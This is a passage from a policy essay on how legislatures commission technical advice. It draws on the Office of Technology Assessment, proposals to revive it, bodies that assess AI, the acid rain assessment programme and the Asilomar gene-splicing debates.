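In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, to review one part of the plan. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) was severely critical. According to *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a critique by the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Pentagon formally asked the office to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". Senator Orrin Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the office's operations.

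Gibbons sent the paper to three analysts, who commended it and told him not to withdraw it, and he didn't. The Heritage Foundation objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, and that experts from the missile defence programme's office and Los Alamos laboratory had questioned the paper's accuracy. Heritage also said that the quality controls at Gibbons's office seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies, and that it had the most doubts about work the board had neither requested nor reviewed.

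Gibbons was right to refuse to withdraw the paper. If a department could have a paper withdrawn by complaining, no committee could have relied on the next one. But he would have lost little by choosing at least one reviewer who favoured missile defence, and his critics would have had a weaker case.

The office returned to the subject with a study that took almost two years. *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported in 1988 that the study had concluded the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" in its first use against a Soviet attack. That year the Associated Press called the office a "nonpartisan player" in a headline, while Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". Both were responding to much the same body of work, so a reputation for fairness evidently had limits even after the repairs.

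### Why Congress closed it

In 1995 Congress stopped funding the office, which by then cost about $21 million a year and had produced roughly 750 studies, papers and memoranda. Goldman blames a lack of demand from members. Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, attributes the closure largely to the conservative wave led by House Speaker Newt Gingrich, who had promised to shrink government.

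The reason given in debate for closing the OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, conceded that the office had "done a good job" but said others could do it. Later events don't support that claim. Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a short time, then returned to its earlier pattern. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had produced 16 by 2019. The OTA's total of 750 includes workshop proceedings and background papers, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap.

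There is better evidence for both of the other accounts. The office survived for more than two decades and closed within a year of a Republican victory, which suggests politics played a part. Some Republicans had long thought it biased, and Democrats had controlled the House the whole time it operated. Yet two Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, tried to save most of it by cutting its budget by about a third and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. They failed, and few of their colleagues seem to have thought they needed the office. Most members of the new majority had never commissioned a study, because normally only committee chairs could request one.

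Speed also mattered, since full reports could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that they often arrived well after the decision. The staff offered briefings, testimony and informal advice in the meantime, but these mostly helped members who already knew whom to call.

Later history slightly favours Goldman's account. Congress never repealed the office's founding law, so reviving it would take only a small appropriation. If partisan dislike had been the only reason for closing it, Democrats should have reopened it when they held both chambers from 2007 to 2011 and from 2021 to 2023, but they did not. However, spending on Congress's own staff is easy to attack in any year.

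### The 2026 bill

Supporters of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment have usually asked for $6 million. Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) requested that amount for fiscal 2026 and reminded appropriators that a House subcommittee had included it for fiscal 2020, but the final spending law had left it out.

On 29 October 2026, the same three Democrats, joined by Democrat Bill Foster and California Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. In the press release announcing it, U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Casten says he is confident judging energy technology but can't claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or gene drives, both of which many members vote on.

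The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year, and would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes, the Research Service answers quick questions on every subject, and the new office would handle both quick and long-range questions about technology.

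An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), shows how some of the same sponsors had planned to handle members' requests. Any member could have requested a study. As far as practicable, the office would have carried out equal numbers of studies for each party and told members how it had decided on their requests. Staff could have used existing research to give briefings and help with drafting without waiting for the board. These clauses respond quite closely to the complaints about the old office.

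A two-week deadline would make the office more useful to someone drafting a bill, but it allows time only to report what researchers already know. For frontier models, that will often be what developers have chosen to publish. The bill also specifies no funding. It had not passed as of early December, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. On 19 November a coalition asked the leaders of both parties in both chambers to restart the old office (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter*, 2026), so the effort may well continue into the next Congress.

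The biotechnology commission's Tech CONNECT proposal is a cheaper alternative. It would create a congressional science adviser, with a deputy, to direct members to expertise that GAO and the Research Service already have, hold monthly off-the-record briefings, and do extra research only when a question fell outside both agencies' remits. The National Academy of Public Administration proposed a similar idea after Congress ordered a study in 2018. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser together, and both normally belong to their chamber's majority. When one party holds both chambers, the minority would have no formal say. The old office's split board existed to prevent that kind of arrangement.

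### Britain's smaller office

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) started in 1989, funded by charitable donations. Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001, so members had seen its work for years before they committed to it. MPs, peers and outside scientists sit on its board. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students on placements of around three months write many of these briefings.

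POST doesn't recommend policies, and it has never had nearly as many permanent posts as the OTA's 143. Its short notes suit a member who has an evening to prepare for a debate. They are much less suited to a new and disputed question that takes months of study, such as whether a particular safety test predicts behaviour after release. POST's survival is only one case, and British parties fight less over Parliament's budget than American parties do over Congress's. Still, a legislature starting from nothing would probably do better to begin with short notes for every member than with long studies for a few committee chairs.

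### The bodies that assess AI

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and the British government supplies its secretariat. An advisory panel, with members nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations, comments on drafts, but the independent writers decide what the text says. They published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in between. The report synthesises published research and recommends no policies. Its main limits are that it covers only general-purpose AI and that its cut-off date leaves every edition somewhat behind the models on sale.

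A UN resolution of 26 August 2025 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. As with the *International AI Safety Report*, the members review existing research and do none of their own. They must report every year and may issue thematic briefs in between. Oweke compares this schedule with those of the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years, and the equivalent body for biodiversity, whose assessments take about three. These longer cycles allow several rounds of review. The UN panel's briefs will get less scrutiny than its annual reports, and judging by the OTA's experience, one of the briefs will cause the panel's first serious dispute.

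Critics disagree about how well the panel is protected from governments. Governments help to set the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries line by line, but the UN panel has no such process. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted a light governing link and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries refused anything that might let governments influence the findings. Oweke represented the developing countries' bloc, so he knows the talks well but probably has some sympathy for its side. He worries that governments can damage a panel's credibility by interfering, but may also ignore findings they had no part in shaping. The resolution left the panel's working rules vague because governments couldn't agree on more. This gives members freedom for now, but few written defences if a powerful government starts to press them.

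Companies are a more immediate worry. Governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of them, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Without these members, the panel would lose some inside knowledge.

Salvaggio's objection to the panel's definition of AI is part of a wider complaint that trying to sound neutral is itself political. He traces the definition through four official documents. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but it dropped that phrase in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 kept the idea that someone designs a system's autonomy, which the panel then left out. But forty people had to accept the panel's sentence, and the OECD had begun removing references to humans years before the panel existed.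 Salvaggio also quotes a passage from the same report in which the panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. A legislator can fairly use the report's findings and write a different definition into the bill.

California used a temporary working group. After vetoing a frontier AI safety bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead it. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and finished in June, in time to influence the state's next frontier AI law. Nine months is quick for work of this kind. But the governor had chosen the leaders just after rejecting the legislature's own bill, so legislators had some reason to ask whether the group was advising them or him. The group also produced a single report, which nobody has a standing duty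 to update.

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission selects up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate, using legal powers to demand information that no parliamentary witness has. Members of the European Parliament can't commission work from the panel. For legislators elsewhere, it is mainly useful as an example of how a bill can create an advisory body for the officials who will later need one.

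None of these bodies measures what AI researchers as a whole agree on. In a 2025 position paper, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, should lead consensus reports on AI policy, starting with pilots and borrowing lessons from the IPCC. Bommasani argues that several institutions now produce or summarise evidence, but none has the job of finding out where the field agrees. Knowing this would help a legislator who has heard two professors contradict each other. He expects the objections that researchers disagree too much and that policy is none of a conference's business, and he rejects both. A harder problem is that NeurIPS has many people who build models, often for the companies concerned, and far fewer who know about biological weapons, labour markets or law. It might produce a good consensus report on whether a safety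 test works, but it would need a lot of outside help to report on whether to license developers.

### Matching the request to the body

The deadline is usually the first constraint on the choice. If a committee votes in ten days, an academy study will arrive too late, so it makes sense to get a quick answer now and commission the longer study for the next bill. Many state legislatures have no technical office of their own, so their realistic choice is often a university group working from a short written brief, plus whatever the international panels have already published.

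| The request | Body to ask | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this claim in the draft bill true?" (days) | In-house office, or a witness who declares their interests | A quick answer can only report existing research |
| "Explain this subject to all members." (weeks to months) | In-house office writing short reviewed notes | Four pages won't settle a real dispute |
| "What are our options, and what would each do?" (several months or more) | In-house office with a politically balanced board | A full study may miss the vote, so ask for interim findings |
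| "Settle a technical question that people will fight over for years." (a year or more) | National academy | It may send recommendations when members wanted options |
| "Design a programme that both parties could support." (one to three years) | Temporary commission | It will campaign for its own plan, and then disband |
| "What does the world's research show about AI risks?" (already published) | International panel | The text may be months old and answers nobody's bill in particular |
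| "Is this particular model dangerous now?" (urgent) | An enforcement agency with legal access to the developer's data | The legislature has to create those powers first |

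## Setting the question and the deadline: acid rain

A legislature can choose a good advisory body and still waste its work by asking a loose question. Congress did this with acid rain. In 1980 it ordered a ten-year study that cost about $570 million, but in 1990 it passed a law before the study's final comparison of costs and benefits came out.

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and motor vehicles also release nitrogen oxides. In the air these gases turn into acids, which winds can carry for hundreds of miles before they reach the ground in rain, snow, fog or dry particles. By the late 1970s scientists suspected that power stations in the Midwest were helping to kill fish in lakes in New York, New England and eastern Canada, and many feared for forests too. Controls would cost one region money and mostly benefit another, so the politics would have been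 hard even if the science had been settled.

### What Congress asked for

The Acid Precipitation Act of 1980, as it stands in the U.S. Code (1994), created the programme that became the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). The Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration chaired it jointly. Nine other departments and agencies had seats, along with four national laboratories and four presidential appointees. Congress expected the nine years of research to cost no more than $45 million.

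The Act listed fourteen things for the research plan to cover, including monitoring rain, modelling how pollution travels, and estimating the economic damage. NAPAP also had to send Congress a progress report every 15 January, with any recommendations it had developed. But the Act did not specify any decision that the results would inform, and it gave nobody new power to regulate.

The same law also commissioned a carbon dioxide study, with much tighter limits. It gave the National Academy of Sciences and the White House science office three years and at most $3 million. Congress listed the subjects on which it wanted recommendations and barred any official from clearing the Academy's part before publication. The Academy published in October 1983, a few months late.

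### Research in place of a vote

By 1981 many scientists accepted that acid rain had helped to acidify several hundred lakes. Courtney Riordan, who managed part of NAPAP's research for the EPA, describes what happened next in *Acid Deposition*. Scientists from the United States and Canada were preparing a treaty, and the Canadians wanted to recommend a single limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year. The Americans preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acidic at each of several levels, from 10 to 40 kilograms. Those estimates would have been very useful to legislators, but nobody had the data to make them, and the talks broke down in 1982.

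Congress was stuck as well. Members from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin wanted to cut emissions. President Reagan opposed cuts, as did members from Midwestern states with high-sulphur coal, who cited gaps in the science and a cost of perhaps $4 billion a year for up to 20 years. Those who wanted cuts agreed to support research instead, on three conditions: opponents had to show why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy, the research had to promise real progress within five to ten years, and Congress had to pay for it.

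These were sensible conditions for a research programme, but nobody had to say which result would change their vote. A member whose state would pay for the controls could support the research without giving anything up. Riordan concludes that people demand more scientific certainty when they agree less about what to do. In Pielke's terms, Congress was treating a dispute about who should pay like a tornado warning, where people share a goal and information can settle what to do.

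### The assessment that kept slipping

NAPAP planned to publish assessments of its findings in 1985, 1987 and 1989. According to GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), an audit requested by a House subcommittee chairman, the staff had nearly finished a draft of the first by the autumn of 1985. J. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist who had just left the timber company Weyerhaeuser to become NAPAP's director of research, thought the draft had too many gaps and assumptions and decided to rework it. He promised it for spring 1986, then October, then the end of the year, then June 1987, and it came out in September 1987.

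NAPAP's staff disagreed about whether the wait was worthwhile. The official who coordinated the draft told GAO that the draft could have gone out by December 1985, while a member of the programme's science committee called it poor work that NAPAP was right to hold back.

The annual reports were up to 13 months late, and none made a recommendation. In April 1986 the head of the EPA told a Senate committee chairman that the administration thought the science was too uncertain for a reasonable decision on further controls. By then, annual spending on the research had reached about $85 million, nearly twice what Congress had first allowed for all nine years.

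### The 1987 summary

The executive summary of the interim assessment caused a worse quarrel than the delay had. Riordan found the scientific chapters valuable but says the summary differed from them in substance and tone. The summary emphasised that lakes, crops and forests were unlikely to change abruptly at current pollution levels.

In *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, David Schindler (1992), an ecologist who had experimentally acidified lakes in Canada, objected to the summary's threshold for damage, among much else. The summary treated lakes as damaged only if their pH was below 5, although studies in three countries had found harm to living things beginning below 6. One lake lost about a third of its species when Schindler's team lowered its pH from 6.5 to 5.05, but the summary's threshold would have classified it as undamaged.

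Kulp later reported in *Acid Rain*, a 1990 article, that 2% of the lake area in New York's Adirondack mountains had a pH below 5 and 10% had a pH below 6. Across the Northeast the figures were 1% and 6%. Moving the threshold from pH 5 to pH 6 therefore increased the amount of "damage" five or six times with no change in the data, much as Douglas's dioxin results depended on how pathologists classified a slide.

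Schindler also complained that the summary left out lake sediment studies showing that Adirondack lakes had become more acidic during the twentieth century. Canada's environment minister called the work "voodoo science". Kulp resigned, and according to Schindler a NAPAP representative soon retracted the summary at a congressional hearing.

The next director, James Mahoney, invited outside criticism and printed it in the public drafts. In its final reports, which ran to more than 6,000 pages, the program accepted that lakes begin to lose species below pH 6. Even so, Schindler thought the new short "highlights" document again played down the chapters' findings.

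### What Congress had when it voted

President George H. W. Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments in November 1990. Congress had the interim assessment, a few thin annual reports and the memory of many briefings. *Acid Test*, a Reason magazine article sympathetic to NAPAP's sceptics, says that NAPAP released its findings document on 27 July 1990. The article wrongly claims that Bush had already signed the bill by then, when in fact both chambers had only passed their own versions.

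NAPAP's integrated assessment, which was meant to compare the costs and benefits of different controls, came out only after the law passed. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, a 1991 Carnegie Mellon University evaluation of the assessment, found gaps in the costs and benefits that mattered most to the decision.

Bush had promised in 1988 to be "the environmental president". According to a National Academies account, the Environmental Defense Fund suggested a market in emissions as a way to keep that promise, and Bush's counsel took up the idea. The law aimed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by ten million tons a year from 1980 levels and let power companies trade the right to emit it. In the law's findings, now *42 USC 7651*, Congress declared that controls on power stations should begin "without delay". The law also gave NAPAP a better question, requiring its *Biennial Report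 to Congress* to evaluate the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the new controls.

### How bad the damage was

Kulp concluded in 1990 that the damage ranged from negligible for crops to modest for some lakes and streams. Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked on the programme, called acid rain an environmental nuisance and not a catastrophe.

They were right about crops and largely right about forests, with a possible exception for red spruce high in the Appalachians. Charles Peterson and David Shriner (2004), in *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface*, recall that nearly everyone close to the data came to blame prolonged drought for most of the slower tree growth. Some early warnings were also wrong. In 1981 the National Academy of Sciences expected the number of acid-dead lakes to more than double by 1990, but it did not. Schindler replies that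 such predictions assumed steady or rising emissions, but sulphur emissions had fallen by a quarter in the northeastern United States and by more than half in eastern Canada.

The real dispute was over what made lakes acidic. Krug argued that acid soils and vegetation were more responsible than rain. In his account, logging had temporarily made the Adirondack lakes less acidic, and they returned to their naturally acidic state after New York stopped the logging in 1915. Scientists tested this by examining fossils of acid-sensitive algae in dated layers of lake mud. They found that the timing of the lakes' acidification matched acid rain, not changes in land use.

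Krug still had a point about other places, such as Florida, which has many naturally acidic lakes. A 1991 study that Schindler cites found that acid rain was the main source of acidity in 75% of acidic lakes and 47% of acidic streams, so other causes were important too, especially in streams. Fish in the Adirondacks were also disappearing about three times as fast as acid rain alone could explain. The damage was modest across the country but serious in a few regions, so describing it to a New York senator as "modest" was misleading.

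Later monitoring showed that the controls worked. NAPAP's 2005 *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* found that power stations emitted 35% less sulphur dioxide in 2002 than in 1990. Sulphate falling in rain and snow over the Northeast had dropped by 40%, and some lakes, including some in the Adirondacks, were beginning to regain their capacity to neutralise acid. This recovery contradicts the 1987 summary, which had expected rapid cuts to do lakes little good. However, NAPAP's models also suggested that some lakes would stay acidic even if power stations emitted no sulphur dioxide. Kulp's forecast of no significant worsening over 50 years at constant pollution levels can no longer be tested because pollution fell.

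### Whether the research delayed the law

*Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes et al., 2019) treats the programme as a case of using scientific uncertainty to delay action. The EPA chief's 1986 letter is good evidence for this, but it's harder to show that the research caused the delay. Reagan and the coal-state members opposed controls anyway. When a new president wanted controls, Congress passed them without waiting for the integrated assessment, which suggests that scientific doubt wasn't the main obstacle.

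Milton Russell goes further in *NAPAP*, calling the programme's influence on the law "virtually nil". He blames poor assessment, slow communication and politicians who wanted a bill more than an explanation. Peterson and Shriner disagree, pointing to hundreds of briefings and technical exchanges between 1984 and 1990. Both can be right. The briefings may well have shaped what staff knew about lakes, but members still had no official document comparing the bills in front of them.

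Schindler calls NAPAP "a mediocre return for a large amount of investment". His example is the programme's computer model of how pollution travels, which had cost more than $27 million by 1987. He thinks it added little to a National Academy committee's 1983 judgment that the exact location of emissions hardly mattered for a problem on this scale. Schindler had reason to resent NAPAP, which had turned down a proposal for joint work at his research site. But he also praises its sediment research, and Peterson and Shriner note that its national lake survey became the baseline for measuring recovery. Russell's summary of NAPAP as "a long-term scientific success and a short-term policy disappointment" fits the evidence best.

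### A written reply to every reviewer

Part of NAPAP's forest research used a review method that any advisory body could copy. In 1989 its staff finished a 104-page report on how tree seedlings respond to pollution. The report had 17 reviewers, while most journals use two or three. Three of the 17 worked for the EPA, and the other 14 came from universities and the Forest Service. Three of the 17 were statisticians. The staff chose the outside reviewers from a list sorted by discipline, and included generalists to judge whether the report as a whole reflected its parts.

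The authors then wrote a memo of 60 single-spaced pages that answered every comment. If a comment led to a change, the memo described the change and gave its location in the text. The laboratory director reviewed both documents and kept them on file.

Peterson was the report's lead author, so he's praising his own work, but the benefits are easy to see. One hostile review out of 17 is less likely to sink a report, and a critic or a legislator's aide can look up how the authors handled an objection.

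A written reply to reviewers matters more than the number of reviewers. NAPAP's annual report for 1985 was reviewed by 59 officials from 12 agencies and four presidential appointees, and their reviews mostly delayed it. The 1987 summary needed a generalist to ask whether it matched the chapters, and a record of the answer. In a report to legislators, the written reply has to cover the summary above all, because many members will read only that.

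### Writing the request

NAPAP's history suggests five steps for anyone who commissions technical advice. In each case, the warning signs had appeared by 1987, and GAO recorded most of them in its audit that April.

The first step is to name the decision and its date, and the 1980 Act did neither. Kulp told GAO that when he arrived in 1985, the programme had no plans to meet specific objectives by 1990. Officials weren't sure whether its authority expired in 1990 or 1991. Anyone reading the Act could have noticed this problem by asking which vote the research was for.

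The second is to list the options. NAPAP's 1984 plan described a suitable assessment, which GAO illustrates with the question of what a 10% cut in sulphur dioxide would do for lakes, forests and buildings. That year the group writing the assessments removed "policy analysis" from its name because the agencies wanted to keep that work for themselves. A review panel had already warned in February 1984 that NAPAP was too conservative in combining its results for policymakers.

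The third step is to ask which findings would change the choice. The abandoned 1985 draft estimated lost fishing in the Adirondacks at $0.7 million to $12 million a year. Refining that estimate could not have settled a vote on controls that might cost $4 billion, though it left out the value of the fish to people who never go fishing. The draft's estimate of damage to buildings, paint and other materials was much larger, at $0.7 billion to $6.7 billion a year. If a bill halved emissions and the damage fell in proportion, it would save $0.35 billion to $3.35 billion a year on materials alone. That is less than $4 billion, but cheaper controls or a large health benefit could have made the benefits exceed the cost.

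So the research worth funding was on damage to materials, effects on health and the cost of controls. Reviewers had found the formulas for materials damage unreliable, which was a reason to improve them. Instead NAPAP let its two economists' appointments lapse, and Kulp said it would fund no more economic analysis until scientists could quantify the effects. Before that it had been spending about $300,000 a year on economic effects, less than half of one per cent of its 1985 budget. It had no task group on human health. NAPAP's 2005 report lists harm to public health among the effects clearly demonstrated in the literature, and it found that the emission cuts had cost significantly less than expected.

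The fourth step is to separate research from assessment. Researchers want to wait for better data, while an assessor has to tell legislators what the existing data mean for the vote. NAPAP had a separate assessment group until October 1985, when the agencies agreed to abolish it and put Kulp in charge of directing research, writing the assessment and speaking for the programme. He spent 153 days of the next fiscal year travelling. The agencies had also planned an outside scientific committee, but talks with the National Academy of Sciences collapsed. According to an Academy official, this was because Kulp wanted control over the committee's membership and topics. Russell argues that assessment must have the same priority as research. To get that priority, it probably needs its own head and budget.

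The last step is to require by law an interim answer on a fixed date. The Act didn't mention NAPAP's assessments, so nobody broke the law when the 1985 assessment failed to appear. A statutory date alone isn't enough, since the annual reports had one and still came late. The carbon dioxide study also had an independent author and didn't need agency clearance, which removed the main causes of NAPAP's delays. Governments negotiating over the ozone layer received a series of assessments during the talks.

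In 1983, a committee following these steps might have sent NAPAP something like this:

> "We expect to vote on sulphur dioxide in March 1986. Our four options are no new controls, cutting emissions by a quarter, cutting them by half, and adding lime to damaged lakes while research continues. By 1 September 1985, please tell us what each would cost, who would pay, and how many lakes would have a pH below 5, and how many below 6, after twenty years. Include effects on health and buildings, and give a range where you can't give a figure. Say which missing facts could change the comparison and how long they'd take to find. Publish on that date, whatever state the research is in, with your reviewers' comments and your replies. If an agency wants a change, it should ask in writing, and you should print the request."

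A committee could send much the same letter about a bill on testing AI models. The acid rain letter couldn't force members to vote in March 1986, and a later Congress could ignore it. A letter like this could also miss a danger that nobody had thought to list. The lake survey and the sediment studies proved useful for questions beyond any one bill, so a legislature that sends such a letter still needs to pay for open-ended research, under a separate budget and without delaying the vote for it.

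## Choosing who sits on the panel: early gene splicing

Once a committee has settled its question and deadline, it still has to decide who will answer. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists proposed rules for their own research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They did so before the research had harmed anyone, and historians still disagree about whether they were the right people to do it.

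### From a phone call to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the human gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Berg to object. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg consulted colleagues and then put off that part of the experiment. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, during the controversy that followed.

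At a conference in June 1973, researchers learned that a newly isolated enzyme made splicing much easier by cutting DNA from different sources so that the pieces stuck together. Those still present on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and *Science* printed their letter in September. The Academy asked Berg to lead the study. He chose the panel's other members himself, and they met for a single day in April 1974.

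That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published their own letter urging scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. Researchers stopped these experiments, although nobody had fallen ill and no law required them to.

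### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Roughly 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg took suggestions for the guest list but made the final choice. Nearly all the guests were molecular biologists, and a few were lawyers. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

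Three working groups had drafted proposals on different kinds of DNA. When the group on bacteria presented its report, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked how many of its members had experience with germs that cause epidemics. The members admitted, rather sheepishly, that they probably all had too little, even though one of their main questions was whether an altered gut bacterium could start an epidemic.

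Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. The working group's report included similar calculations, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Specialists accepted the point only in 1977, at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. A panel with more infection experts might have agreed on milder rules two years earlier, so the narrow guest list may have hurt the gene-splicing researchers too.

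The group on animal viruses was ready to let most work proceed under existing cancer-virus precautions. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, attached a minority report, which he alone signed, arguing that the work should wait for bacteria and viruses designed to be safer. A day later the group issued an amended report, in which all eight signatories agreed that many of these experiments needed both secure laboratories and safer organisms.

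On the third evening the lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say and that accidents could bring lawsuits. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, handed it out in the morning and needed agreement by noon. Only four or five people voted against it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he couldn't support wording he hadn't seen.

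### Matching precautions to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It classes experiments as minimal, low, moderate or high risk.

Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature counted as minimal risk. Researchers had to wear laboratory coats, disinfect promptly, and not eat or smoke at the bench. Inserting random pieces of mammal or bird DNA into bacteria counted as moderate risk, because the pieces might contain hidden viruses. That work required gloves, safety cabinets, bacteria that grew poorly outside the laboratory, and a laboratory kept at low air pressure so that air flowed in and not out. Some experiments had to wait, including splicing toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

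The organisers admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", so they set stricter standards at the beginning, called the classes provisional and recommended regular reassessment. They also listed what nobody knew, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and noted that molecular biologists don't usually study such questions. At the meeting, Sydney Brenner of Britain's Medical Research Council championed the weakened bacteria, which gave researchers a way to make risky experiments safer as well as a reason to postpone them.

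NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

### Cambridge chooses a different panel

On 23 June 1976, Fredrickson issued full NIH guidelines that defined four levels of laboratory, from P1 to P4, with P4 the most secure. That same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), Mayor Alfred Vellucci had learned about the plan from a local newspaper. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, but he also asked reasonable questions, such as why the laboratory had to be in one of the country's most densely populated cities. After a second hearing in July, councillors voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on P3 and P4 work, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* recorded,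 and agreed to set up a review board.

In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the panel's members. He rejected a proposal to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a proposal for a panel of biologists, because biologists were the ones in dispute and most people who understood the subject already had a settled view.

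So Sullivan appointed residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a nun who served on a hospital board, and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner chaired the board. It wasn't entirely neutral, because one member, the Tufts University scholar Sheldon Krimsky, was sympathetic to the activist group Science for the People. The board could hire scientific consultants, inspect laboratory designs and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT.

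In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. The Harvard Crimson found that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, both admired the board's work. The council then passed an ordinance that banned P4 research. Time's 1977 article *Doomsday* described the new standards as only slightly stricter than NIH's. According to the National Library of Medicine, one addition required university safety committees to include representatives of laboratory technicians.

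The board's success shows that people without specialist training can handle a technical dispute if they have time, a narrow question and access to experts. It is weaker evidence that they could have written the rules themselves, because the board started from guidelines that scientists had already drafted. The restrictions also limited research. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the ordinance forbade work that NIH allowed.

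### Congress considers a law

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills in Congress between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and mildest, mainly to override local rules for a limited time. Senator Edward Kennedy's 1977 bill went much further. According to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile article in Reason, a federal commission would have licensed laboratories, sent inspectors and fined violators up to $10,000 a day.

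Biologists lobbied hard against such laws. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) credits Norton Zinder and others with persuading New York's governor to veto a state bill in the summer of 1977. Zinder had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause. Kennedy postponed action on his own bill that September, and the legislation eventually died in a House committee, partly because two of its chairmen disliked each other.

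The scientists' position was more consistent than it looks, because they had asked for caution under rules they could revise quickly, never for a licensing commission. Fredrickson also preferred guidelines because they were easier to change than regulations, but they didn't change quickly. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was that they had no clear procedure for revision, so any proposal to relax them looked like a violation.

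Meanwhile, the Falmouth conclusions and a direct test by NIH researchers made the evidence more reassuring. The researchers spliced DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to it. The spliced form was far less infectious than the virus itself. Revised guidelines in January 1979 eased the requirements for *E. coli* experiments and added a procedure for further changes.

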